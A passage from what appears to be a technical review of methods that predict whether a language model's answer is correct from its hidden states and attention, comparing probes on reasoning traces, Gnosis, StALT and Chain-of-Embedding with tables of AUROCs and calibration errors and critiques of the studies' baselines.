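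Those answers come from RAGTruth, the same benchmark on which Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 with one score per answer. Part of the difference may arise because their answers were written by six models, whose rates of bad answers ranged from about 9% to over 50%. A probe can rank answers from such a mix fairly well by recognising the style of the weaker models. Averaging over the whole answer may also reveal a signal that is too faint to detect in any single token. If so, finer labels would not always give better detection.

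Entity probes may respond to more than false entities. Obeso and colleagues tested them on MATH problems, which have no entities to label, and scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The linear probes predicted whether the final answer was wrong with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, although their training data contained no mathematics problems. For the smaller model, semantic entropy did equally well. The test compared solutions to different problems, so the probes may only have detected which problems were hard.

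## When does correctness become readable in a reasoning model's chain of thought?

Suppose a reasoning model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It adds 33 multiples of 3 to 20 multiples of 5 and writes 53. It then writes "wait", subtracts the six multiples of 15, which it had counted twice, and writes 47. Finally, it lists the numbers, gets 47 again and stops.

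When the model writes 53, its latest answer is wrong, but its final answer will be right. While it subtracts the multiples of 15, its approach is right, but the latest answer in the trace is still wrong. "Correct" can therefore refer to the latest answer, the current approach or the final result, and the same hidden state may need a different label for each. *ChainSearch* contrasts this with truthfulness, which researchers can judge once, after the response is complete. Correctness can change at several tokens in a trace, so researchers have to search over positions as well as layers.

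A probe's task also depends on whether the trace already contains an answer. Before an answer appears, the probe has to forecast whether the model will reach the correct one, whereas afterwards it can check the answer given. Checking should be easier, because the hidden state can reflect how well a definite answer fits the question and the earlier working. But a forecast is more useful for saving compute, because it comes before the model has generated most of its tokens.

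### Checking intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied checking. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and merged any part without an answer into the nearest part that had one. Each resulting chunk contains an intermediate answer, which Gemini compared with the reference answer. In the counting example, the chunk that ends in 53 would count as wrong, although the trace's final answer is correct.

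Their probe could be linear or have a small hidden layer. They kept the smallest probe from the ten settings that did best on validation data, and it was linear in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of synthetic logic questions. Probes on larger models generally did better. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reached an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

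The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

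Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as below 0.1, but only 18 of the 24 are. Low errors are also easier to reach when nearly all answers are right. About 84% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's intermediate answers on GSM8K were correct, so a probe that scored every answer at 0.84 would be well calibrated but could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The AUROCs don't have that problem, but they don't show what information the probe uses. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced more than eight chunks per test problem, and many of these probably repeat an earlier answer. Attention can carry information forward from earlier chunks, so the hidden state may reflect that several attempts agreed, which anyone could see by reading the trace. The study doesn't compare the probe with text or token-confidence baselines, and it has no within-question test.

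### Moving the probe to other problems

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, probes trained on one dataset often ranked answers well on another:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Calibration worsened more than ranking did. On AIME, the calibration error was 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME and 0.25 to 0.31 for the others. A likely reason is that only 35% of the model's intermediate answers in the training data were correct on AIME, compared with 77% on MATH, so a probe that has learned the MATH rate will tend to score AIME answers too high.

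Results for the other models vary. The probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.89 on GSM8K for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but only 0.55 for QwQ-32B. The transfer tables for these models repeat one set of same-dataset scores for every model, so the gains and losses listed there are unreliable.

The probe for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the reasoning model's, but it had fewer training examples, and the solutions it read were shorter. Zhang and colleagues treated each Llama response as a single chunk, so 1,000 problems supplied at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 from the reasoning model. They also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, which makes the tests more similar but doesn't remove the difference in training data.

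### Reading correctness before the next answer

Zhang and colleagues trained another probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH traces to see whether the signal appears before an answer does. They took the hidden state at the end of every paragraph and labelled it by whether the next intermediate answer was right. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

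These accuracies mean little on their own, because always predicting "correct" would be about 77% accurate if the test data resembled the training data. But the AUROC also rose as the model got closer to its answer.

The test set had 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, so at least 85% of these readings came after an earlier answer in the same trace and are not pure forecasts. If the model has just written 47 and is checking it, its next answer will probably be 47 again. A probe could then predict whether the next answer is correct by judging the previous one. Testing only the first chunk of each trace would remove this possibility.

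### Forecasts from start to finish

Afzal and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the final answer would be right, using the hidden state at the last prompt token and after each tenth of the chain. Both models were instruction-tuned and wrote at most 512 tokens, so the traces are much shorter than a reasoning model's. The table shows accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of the text baseline, BERT, on the complete response.

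| Model and problems | Before writing | 10% | 50% | 90% | Complete | BERT, complete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
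| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

Seeing the working hardly helped for Llama on olympiad and school problems. Differences of a few points could again be due to chance, so the clearest gains are on AQuA.

Mistral's jump from 67.4% to 80.2% in the last tenth on AQuA probably comes from the model checking its result against the multiple-choice options. When the result matched none of them, Mistral often wrote that the question might contain a mistake. That remark is a sign of failure in plain text, which would help explain why BERT did well there too.

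A monitor that runs while the model is writing can't use these checkpoints directly, because nobody knows where the 10% mark falls until the response is finished.

### Four tokens of reasoning

David instead placed checkpoints at fixed numbers of reasoning tokens, from 4 to 512. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH and half from the two hardest. At each checkpoint, a linear probe used the average of the last four tokens' hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after four reasoning tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred.

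Four tokens are too few to begin solving a problem, so this is close to a pre-generation probe. Much of the AUROC could also come from the mix of problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 72.6% of its correct answers came from the easy group, but only 18.0% of its wrong ones did. Someone who knew nothing except a problem's group would get an AUROC of:

0.726 × 0.820 + ½ × (0.726 × 0.180 + 0.274 × 0.820) ≈ 0.77

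The first product covers pairs where the correct answer is from the easy group and the wrong one is from the hard group. The bracket covers pairs from the same group, which count half because they are ties. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than which group a problem was in. It could still have been detecting difficulty, since problems within a group also differ in difficulty.

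After 32 tokens, the AUROC had risen to 0.84 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, but the combined figures got worse at later checkpoints. David attributes this to selection. Easy problems tend to have short traces, which drop out at later checkpoints and leave mostly failed attempts at hard problems. Within each group, accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the decline doesn't show that the signal fades as a model reasons. When the test included only long traces, the early AUROC was still above 0.84.

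The baselines were next-token entropy and the length of the text so far, which together reached at most 0.59. But every trace at a given checkpoint has the same number of reasoning tokens, so their current length can't separate them. A better baseline would predict the total length, because long solutions ran into the 512-token limit.

Hidden states contain some information about a trace's total length. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to tell which tenth of a trace a token came from. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe was right 35.9% of the time overall and 21.2% on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, compared with 10% by chance. A correctness probe could use the same information, since a trace that is far from finished is more likely to hit a length limit or to concern a hard problem.

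A test with more models also points to an early signal. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, predicted mathematical errors in seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their classifier used changes in a probe's score over the prompt and the chain of thought. On average across the models, it predicted errors almost as well with the first 5% of the chain as with all of it. Because its input included the prompt, much of the signal may come from the question rather than the reasoning.

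They also found that single-token readings are unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a result at one checkpoint may depend on exactly which token the researchers read.

### Does an early signal mean an early decision?

Afzal and colleagues tested whether success is predictable after a few tokens because the model has already worked out its answer. They interrupted Llama during its chain of thought and told it to answer immediately. At the halfway point, the interrupted answer matched the final one on 28 of 100 olympiad problems, although the probe had been about as accurate before the first token as it ever became. This suggests that the early prediction doesn't depend on a finished answer. But the test was imperfect, because even after 99% of the chain only 57 answers matched.

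*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a stricter criterion, counting a model as committed once the answer it gave on request was correct at that point and at every later point tested. Models usually met this criterion only near the end of the chain of thought.

A probe may also detect an answer that the model is about to mention but will not choose. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied puzzles with several named candidates, using probes to predict which candidate the model would name rather than whether it was right. They took correct solutions that Qwen3.5-4B wrote with its thinking mode off, and read the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when the correct one had not yet appeared in the text. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of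 the time, against 23.4% by chance. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy at reading it was 18% sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. The late rise that Zhang and colleagues found within chunks could have a similar cause, since a model that is about to write an answer must represent it, and a probe can then detect whether it is correct.

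The pattern was different for Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on. On multiple-choice questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer far better than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Still, researchers can't assume that a model has settled on an answer just because a probe can read it.

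### Measuring movement without labels

The probes above need thousands of labelled answers. Some researchers instead measure how much the hidden states change during a trace and test whether that predicts success. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states over segments of 500 tokens in three reasoning models. Less total movement between consecutive segments indicated success, with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the best measure of token confidence. But total movement grows with the number of segments, and the main comparison did not include trace length as a baseline.

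Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, did compare their measure with length. They call it StALT. For each token t and layer l, they compute how far the hidden state h has moved since the previous token, and how much the layer has changed the current token's state:

movement(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

change(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

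The changes determine how much each layer counts:

weight(t, l) = exp(change(t, l)) / sum over all layers k of exp(change(t, k))

StALT is the weighted sum of the layers' movements at each token, averaged over the trace. Suppose that at one token, a two-layer model has changes of 5 and 2 and movements of 10 and 4. The weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the token contributes about 9.7. The layer with the largest change gets most of the weight because the weights depend exponentially on the changes. For the Qwen3 models, using only that layer gave practically the same AUROCs.

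A higher StALT indicates success. This is compatible with the result of Vilas and colleagues because StALT is an average per token, while their measure is a total. A short trace can move a lot from token to token and still cover less total distance.

The table compares the AUROC of StALT with that of two other label-free scores, length (shorter is better) and average token entropy (lower is better). GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

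| Questions | Qwen3-8B: StALT | Length | Entropy | gpt-oss-20b: StALT | Length | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

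Across three Qwen3 models and these five sets of questions, StALT did better than length in nine cases, tied in four and did worse in two. For the other two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and SmolLM3-3B, length did better every time. StALT's advantage over length therefore seems specific to Qwen3, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first observed the pattern. StALT usually did better than entropy, except for the Qwen3 models on subjects that depend more on recall.

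StALT still predicted success among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces of similar length, so it isn't simply another measure of length. It also works on unfinished traces, whose final length isn't known yet. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.69 with the first quarter of the tokens and 0.74 with all of them.

Supervised probes probably extract more, but no matched test has shown this. Ghasemabadi and Niu's classifier, which reads the whole generation, had an AUROC of 0.96 for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, while StALT had an AUROC of 0.69 for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. But the problems were different, and Ghasemabadi and Niu removed responses without a valid answer.

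### Which studies forecast and which check?

Several of these studies do both, depending on where they read the trace:

| Study | What the method reads | Forecast or check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | End of a chunk | Check of the answer in that chunk |
| Zhang and colleagues, earlier paragraphs | Points within a chunk | Forecast of the next answer, usually with an earlier answer available to check |
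| Afzal and colleagues | Last prompt token | Forecast |
| Afzal and colleagues | 10% to 90% of the response | Forecast at first, mixed later |
| Afzal and colleagues | Complete response | Check |
| David | First 4 to 512 reasoning tokens | Forecast at first, possibly mixed later |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Prompt and first 5% of the chain | Forecast |
| Vilas and colleagues; Furuya and Tanimura | Movement over the full trace | Check of a finished attempt |
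| Kirin | First 48 tokens, only where they state no answer | Forecast |

Researchers can't tell the two apart from the position alone. Kirin cut responses to logic questions just before the final answer line and found that 56% of the truncated responses already stated the correct conclusion. David removed obvious statements of the answer but notes that partial results, such as some of the answer's digits, could still have helped the probe.

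## Does reading the whole generation work better than reading one token?

A probe on one token of a 12,000-token trace doesn't use the hidden states of the other 11,999. The last token can still draw on everything before it through attention, but its last hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, so it may keep little of the earlier working. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes last-layer hidden states as a lossy summary of the preceding text. Fujikawa and Sato got better results on long factual answers from classifiers that combined all the tokens.

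In December 2025, Ghasemabadi and Niu applied this idea mainly to reasoning models. Their method, Gnosis, reads the last-layer hidden states of the whole prompt and response, together with the model's attention patterns.

### How Gnosis works

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head has an attention map, a square table with a row and a column for every token. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. For a sequence of 1,200 tokens, each map has 1.44 million entries.

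The hidden states and attention maps both grow with the length of the text, so Gnosis first shrinks them to a fixed size. It pools the hidden states to 192 positions, each covering about 62 tokens in a 12,000-token sequence. It shrinks each attention map to a 256-by-256 grid and uses the maps from only one layer in five.

A small encoder then uses convolutions to combine each of the 192 positions with its neighbours at several distances, followed by attention layers that compare all the positions and condense them into one vector, z₁.

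A second encoder describes each attention map using a small network of the kind used to recognise images and a set of fixed statistics, such as how widely the head spreads its attention and how much of it falls on nearby tokens. The encoder arranges these descriptions in a grid by layer and head, combines neighbouring entries, and condenses the grid into a second vector, z₂.

A small network g turns the two vectors into a single probability that the answer is right:

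p = sigmoid(g(z₁, z₂))

Gnosis has about 5 million trained parameters, compared with a few thousand for a typical linear probe. The language model stays frozen.

For training, each model wrote two solutions to each of about 14,000 competition mathematics problems and one answer to each of 40,000 trivia questions, about 68,000 responses in all. Ghasemabadi and Niu labelled the responses automatically and discarded those without a valid answer. For gpt-oss-20b, generating the data and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs and cost about $25.

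### Results for five models

The mathematics test combines the 2022 and 2023 AMC 12, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. The trivia questions come from the same source as the training questions but don't overlap with them. Gnosis was not trained on MMLU-Pro. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
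| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The scores are high for the Qwen3 models, especially on mathematics, and lower for gpt-oss-20b, the only model from another family. On trivia, token entropy reached 0.79 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.04 less than Gnosis, compared with a gap of 0.23 for Qwen3-1.7B.

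The highest score in the table, 0.97, is the one most affected by removing unfinished responses. That filter excluded 36% of Qwen3-8B's mathematics responses, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four models.

### Where does the gain over one token come from?

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a single-token probe only on Qwen3-1.7B. The probe follows the design of Zhang and colleagues and reads the hidden state of the final answer token. They also trained each half of Gnosis separately:

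| Method | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The full method outperforms the probe by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.11. The paper's text gives a range of 0.07 to 0.18, which doesn't match its table. Gnosis is also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.19 to 0.23 for the probe.

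Most of the gain remains without the attention maps. But the hidden-state half reads more tokens than the probe and is also a much larger classifier, with 2.6 million parameters, so its size could explain some of the gain. Ghasemabadi and Niu also pooled the hidden states of the whole sequence into one vector and passed it to a simple network. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, lower than the single-token probe's 0.86. Reading every token therefore doesn't help by itself, and the gain depends on learning how to combine them.

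Applying a single-token probe to every token doesn't work well either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which studied probes for concepts rather than correctness, fitted a direction at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. In every comparison, this did worse than reading the last token alone. The direction was fitted to hidden states at the end of the text, and hidden states elsewhere are distributed differently.

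The single-token probe may also be a weak baseline. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) found that the best place to read differed between models, even on the same questions about films. It was near the middle layers for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the final layers for Qwen2.5-7B. Using Mistral's best layer and token on either of the other two models lowered the AUROC by about 0.07. Some of the gain from reading everything therefore comes from not having to choose a layer and token.

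Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoid the choice by treating the hidden states as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns, and the numbers in each hidden state in place of colours. Their classifier, ACT-ViT, adapts a network built for image recognition. It did better than ordinary probes across 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Gnosis reads all tokens but only the last layer, which could make it somewhat less accurate. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in a model that answers questions about images. A linear probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.62, while a probe on the best layer reached 0.96.

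### Does the order of the tokens matter?

Short answers seem to need a much simpler method than Gnosis. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) studied answers of at most 64 tokens. Its method, LOTUS, reads the hidden state at nine middle layers. For each number in the hidden state, it records the highest value across the answer's tokens, along with values near the top and bottom of the range. It also records how much the numbers change between layers. It then compresses these summaries to 896 numbers and passes them to a standard classifier.

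LOTUS discards token order. In a second version, Sharma and colleagues divided each answer into consecutive segments and kept them separate. This raised the AUROC by less than 0.004 and used up to eight times as many numbers. The highest values alone did almost as well as the full set of summaries.

The convolutions in Gnosis, which depend on order, added 0.03 on mathematics. Order may matter more when a model revises its answer several times, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

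Sharma and colleagues also ran a within-question test, which holds difficulty fixed, on two datasets. LOTUS and ACT-ViT still had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88, so on short answers these methods do more than recognise hard questions. The AUROC of a third detector, HARP, which scores tokens from the last layer, fell from about 0.79 to 0.68 on one dataset. The study included no plain single-token probe, so it doesn't measure the gain over reading one token.

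### When do attention maps help?

For Qwen3-1.7B, attention maps were as informative as hidden states on mathematics and slightly more informative on MMLU-Pro, but much less informative on trivia, where adding them to the hidden states did not help. Ghasemabadi and Niu suggest that hidden states contain most of what matters for factual recall, while attention adds information about the structure of long reasoning.

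*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* fits the first half of this explanation. Its questions have short answers, and a probe that read attention from all 32 layers had an AUROC of 0.73, far below the best hidden-state probe.

Some evidence also suggests that attention reflects how a model uses its reasoning. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) examined 100 correct solutions to GSM8K problems. As the model wrote its answer, its attention moved steadily from earlier to later parts of the reasoning. A classifier could check for departures from this pattern.

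Attention can also help with short answers when they must stay faithful to a document. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), a detector that used only attention found unsupported tokens better than hidden-state probes at three layers did. This makes sense because attention shows which parts of the document the model used.

The attention half of Gnosis is sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.92 to 0.68 when the attention maps were 64 by 64 instead of 256 by 256. Ghasemabadi and Niu chose at least part of the design by comparing results on the same three benchmarks used for the main results, so those results are probably slightly too high.

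### Comparisons with other judges

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that read each question and answer and gave a score from 0 to 1. They write that Gnosis surpasses Gemini on mathematics and MMLU-Pro, but their table shows Gemini ahead on both for answers from gpt-oss-20b, with 0.92 against 0.85 on mathematics and 0.78 against 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. Gemini was also ahead on trivia answers from Qwen3-1.7B, with 0.90 against 0.87, but behind on trivia answers from the other models in the table.

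Gemini's AUROC of 0.92 is doubtful. The table also gives its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged answers are wrong as a judge flags more answers, as 0.64. But the appendix implies that about 45% of gpt-oss-20b's valid answers were wrong, and at that rate a judge with an AUROC of 0.92 can't have an area below about 0.73. Gemini may have judged a different set of answers, with fewer mistakes. The released training data for gpt-oss-20b is labelled "lowthinking", so the model probably used low reasoning effort for at least some of the experiments.

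The other external judges were two reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stronger one had an AUROC of 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics answers, against 0.95 for Gnosis. It reads only text, so most of Gnosis's performance on this test can be achieved without hidden states. It also wasn't trained on these labels, and a text classifier trained on them might close more of the gap.

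The study has no such text baseline, and no baseline for length or difficulty. In Kirin, a probe on hidden states early in the reasoning predicted success on logic questions with an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier that saw the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.64, and one that used only surface features reached 0.52. The hidden states therefore seem to add twice as much when the probe is compared with the surface-feature classifier (0.24) as when it is compared with the text classifier (0.12).

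Length is a particular concern for Gnosis because the response's length can still be inferred after the prompt and response are shrunk to 192 positions. A 200-token prompt fills 32 of those positions if the response has 1,000 tokens, but only three if it has 12,000. Gnosis could learn that a short prompt section means a long response, and long responses are more often wrong. In tests by Furuya and Tanimura, length alone predicted success fairly well for Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

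The mix of contests also helps any classifier that detects difficulty, since the AMC 12 is a qualifying round for the harder AIME. Subhnil and colleagues got a lower AUROC from a probe on whole traces when all the problems were hard.

### Scoring an unfinished response

Gnosis trains only on complete responses but can also score partial ones, because it reduces a sequence of any length to a fixed size. On mathematics and trivia, it came close to its best accuracy with only the first 40% of the response, and already matched the single-token probe and the reward model given the full response.

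This result mixes forecasting and checking, because Ghasemabadi and Niu don't report separate results for partial responses that contain no answer yet. The score may also rely on the same signs of difficulty as a pre-generation probe, because the partial response includes the question.

### The cost of reading attention maps

Ghasemabadi and Niu report that Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to score a response, whether the limit is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. The reward model takes 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher one. But Gnosis's scoring time is independent of length only after the attention maps have been shrunk, and the paper doesn't separately report the time needed to produce them.

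A full map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million entries, which take up 288 MB at two bytes each. Suppose a model has 30 layers with 16 heads each. One layer in five gives six layers and 96 maps:

96 × 288 MB ≈ 27.6 GB

Doubling the length to 24,000 tokens would quadruple this to about 111 GB. A program could save memory by computing and shrinking the maps one at a time, but it would still have to compute every entry. Modern software for running language models normally avoids storing these maps, so using Gnosis would mean changing that software or recomputing the attention.

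Leaving out the attention maps avoids this drawback. It lowers the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B by 0.03 on mathematics and 0.02 on MMLU-Pro and doesn't change it on trivia, so it is probably the better choice for many uses.

Zhuang and colleagues read the whole trace in another way, by adding one special token where a score is wanted. While a language model writes, it stores two vectors per token at each layer, called keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones. The special token attends to these stored vectors at every layer, and a small network converts its final hidden state into a score. Low-rank adapters change how the model processes the special token but are off for all other tokens, so the model's answers stay the same.

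The training target moves from 0.5 at the start of a trace towards 1 if the answer is right, or towards 0 if it is wrong:

target at token t = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t / T

Here T is the length of the trace, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Halfway through a correct trace, the target is 0.75. This target requires no labels for individual steps, but it assumes that the evidence builds up evenly, which is unlikely for a trace that goes wrong at one step.

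### Chain-of-Embedding

Gnosis needs tens of thousands of labelled responses, but *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that works without any. Like Gnosis, the score uses every token of the response, but it measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

At each layer l, the method averages the hidden states of all the output tokens to get one vector, hₗ. It then measures the length of the step to the next layer and the angle between the two vectors:

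Mₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

Aₗ = arccos(hₗ · hₗ₊₁ / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊₁‖))

For Qwen2-7B, correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller angles, relative to the overall change from the first vector to the last. Wang and colleagues combine the two measures in two ways. In both cases, a higher score indicates a correct answer:

CoE-R = average over layers of (Mₗ / M_total − Aₗ / A_total)

CoE-C = (1/L) × √[(Σ Mₗ cos Aₗ)² + (Σ Mₗ sin Aₗ)²]

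M_total and A_total are the distance and angle between the first vector and the last, and L is the number of layers. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow of length Mₗ pointing in the direction Aₗ. It joins the arrows end to end, measures the distance from start to finish, and divides by L. Two arrows of lengths 3 and 4 give 7/2 = 3.5 if they point the same way and 5/2 = 2.5 if they are at right angles.

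Adding the same amount to every angle rotates the whole chain of arrows without changing its length. CoE-C therefore penalises differences in angle between layers rather than large angles, even though large angles were the reason for including angles in the score. The angles made little difference for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, where step length alone came within 0.02 of CoE-C in all four subject areas. They mattered more for the older Llama 2.

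The original tests used seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows average AUROCs, with the best of ten other label-free methods in the last column.

| Subject | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

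For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. The averages obscure this failure. CoE-C reached 0.77 for the same model. Without labels showing which answers are right, a user can't tell when a score ranks them backwards.

Both scores did much worse when Ghasemabadi and Niu tested them on newer models. For Qwen3-1.7B, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.60 on mathematics, 0.58 on trivia and 0.55 on MMLU-Pro. On trivia, it did well only for gpt-oss-20b, where its AUROC was 0.78, about the same as that of token entropy. The scores possibly did worse because these models write far longer responses, so a mistake has less effect on the average. The new tests also used different questions, so this explanation remains untested.

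Some of these figures may be wrong. The table lists the same five CoE-C results on mathematics for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, even though the two models have quite different error rates.

### Is this self-awareness?

"Monitoring" would describe Gnosis more accurately than "self-awareness", the term Ghasemabadi and Niu use, or "a form of introspection", the phrase in their announcement. The language model doesn't receive the score and would write the same answer without Gnosis. The added network learned the signs of a mistake from external labels.

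Research on introspection in a stricter sense tests what the model itself reports, whereas Gnosis involves no report from the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and measured how this changed what the model said about its own state. The model sometimes detected the inserted concept and named it correctly.

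Gnosis doesn't need to run on the model that wrote the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it on Qwen3-1.7B and used it, without further training, to judge answers from two larger models in the same family. The models' hidden states differ in size, so the small model presumably has to process the larger model's text. The table compares its AUROCs with those of a Gnosis trained on each larger model.

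| Answers from | Test | Trained on the same model | Trained on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Access to the writing model's own states added at most 0.03. Calibration suffered more without it, with the error for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics rising from 0.05 to 0.18. If the small model did read the text, an outside reader could get nearly all of the signal, as Obeso and colleagues found for their probes on long texts. Ghasemabadi and Niu found that transfer works best between models that write in a similar style, and less well from a reasoning model to an instruction-tuned one. Gnosis may therefore rely partly on how mistakes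 look in a particular kind of text.

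## Can a probe find the step at which reasoning fails?

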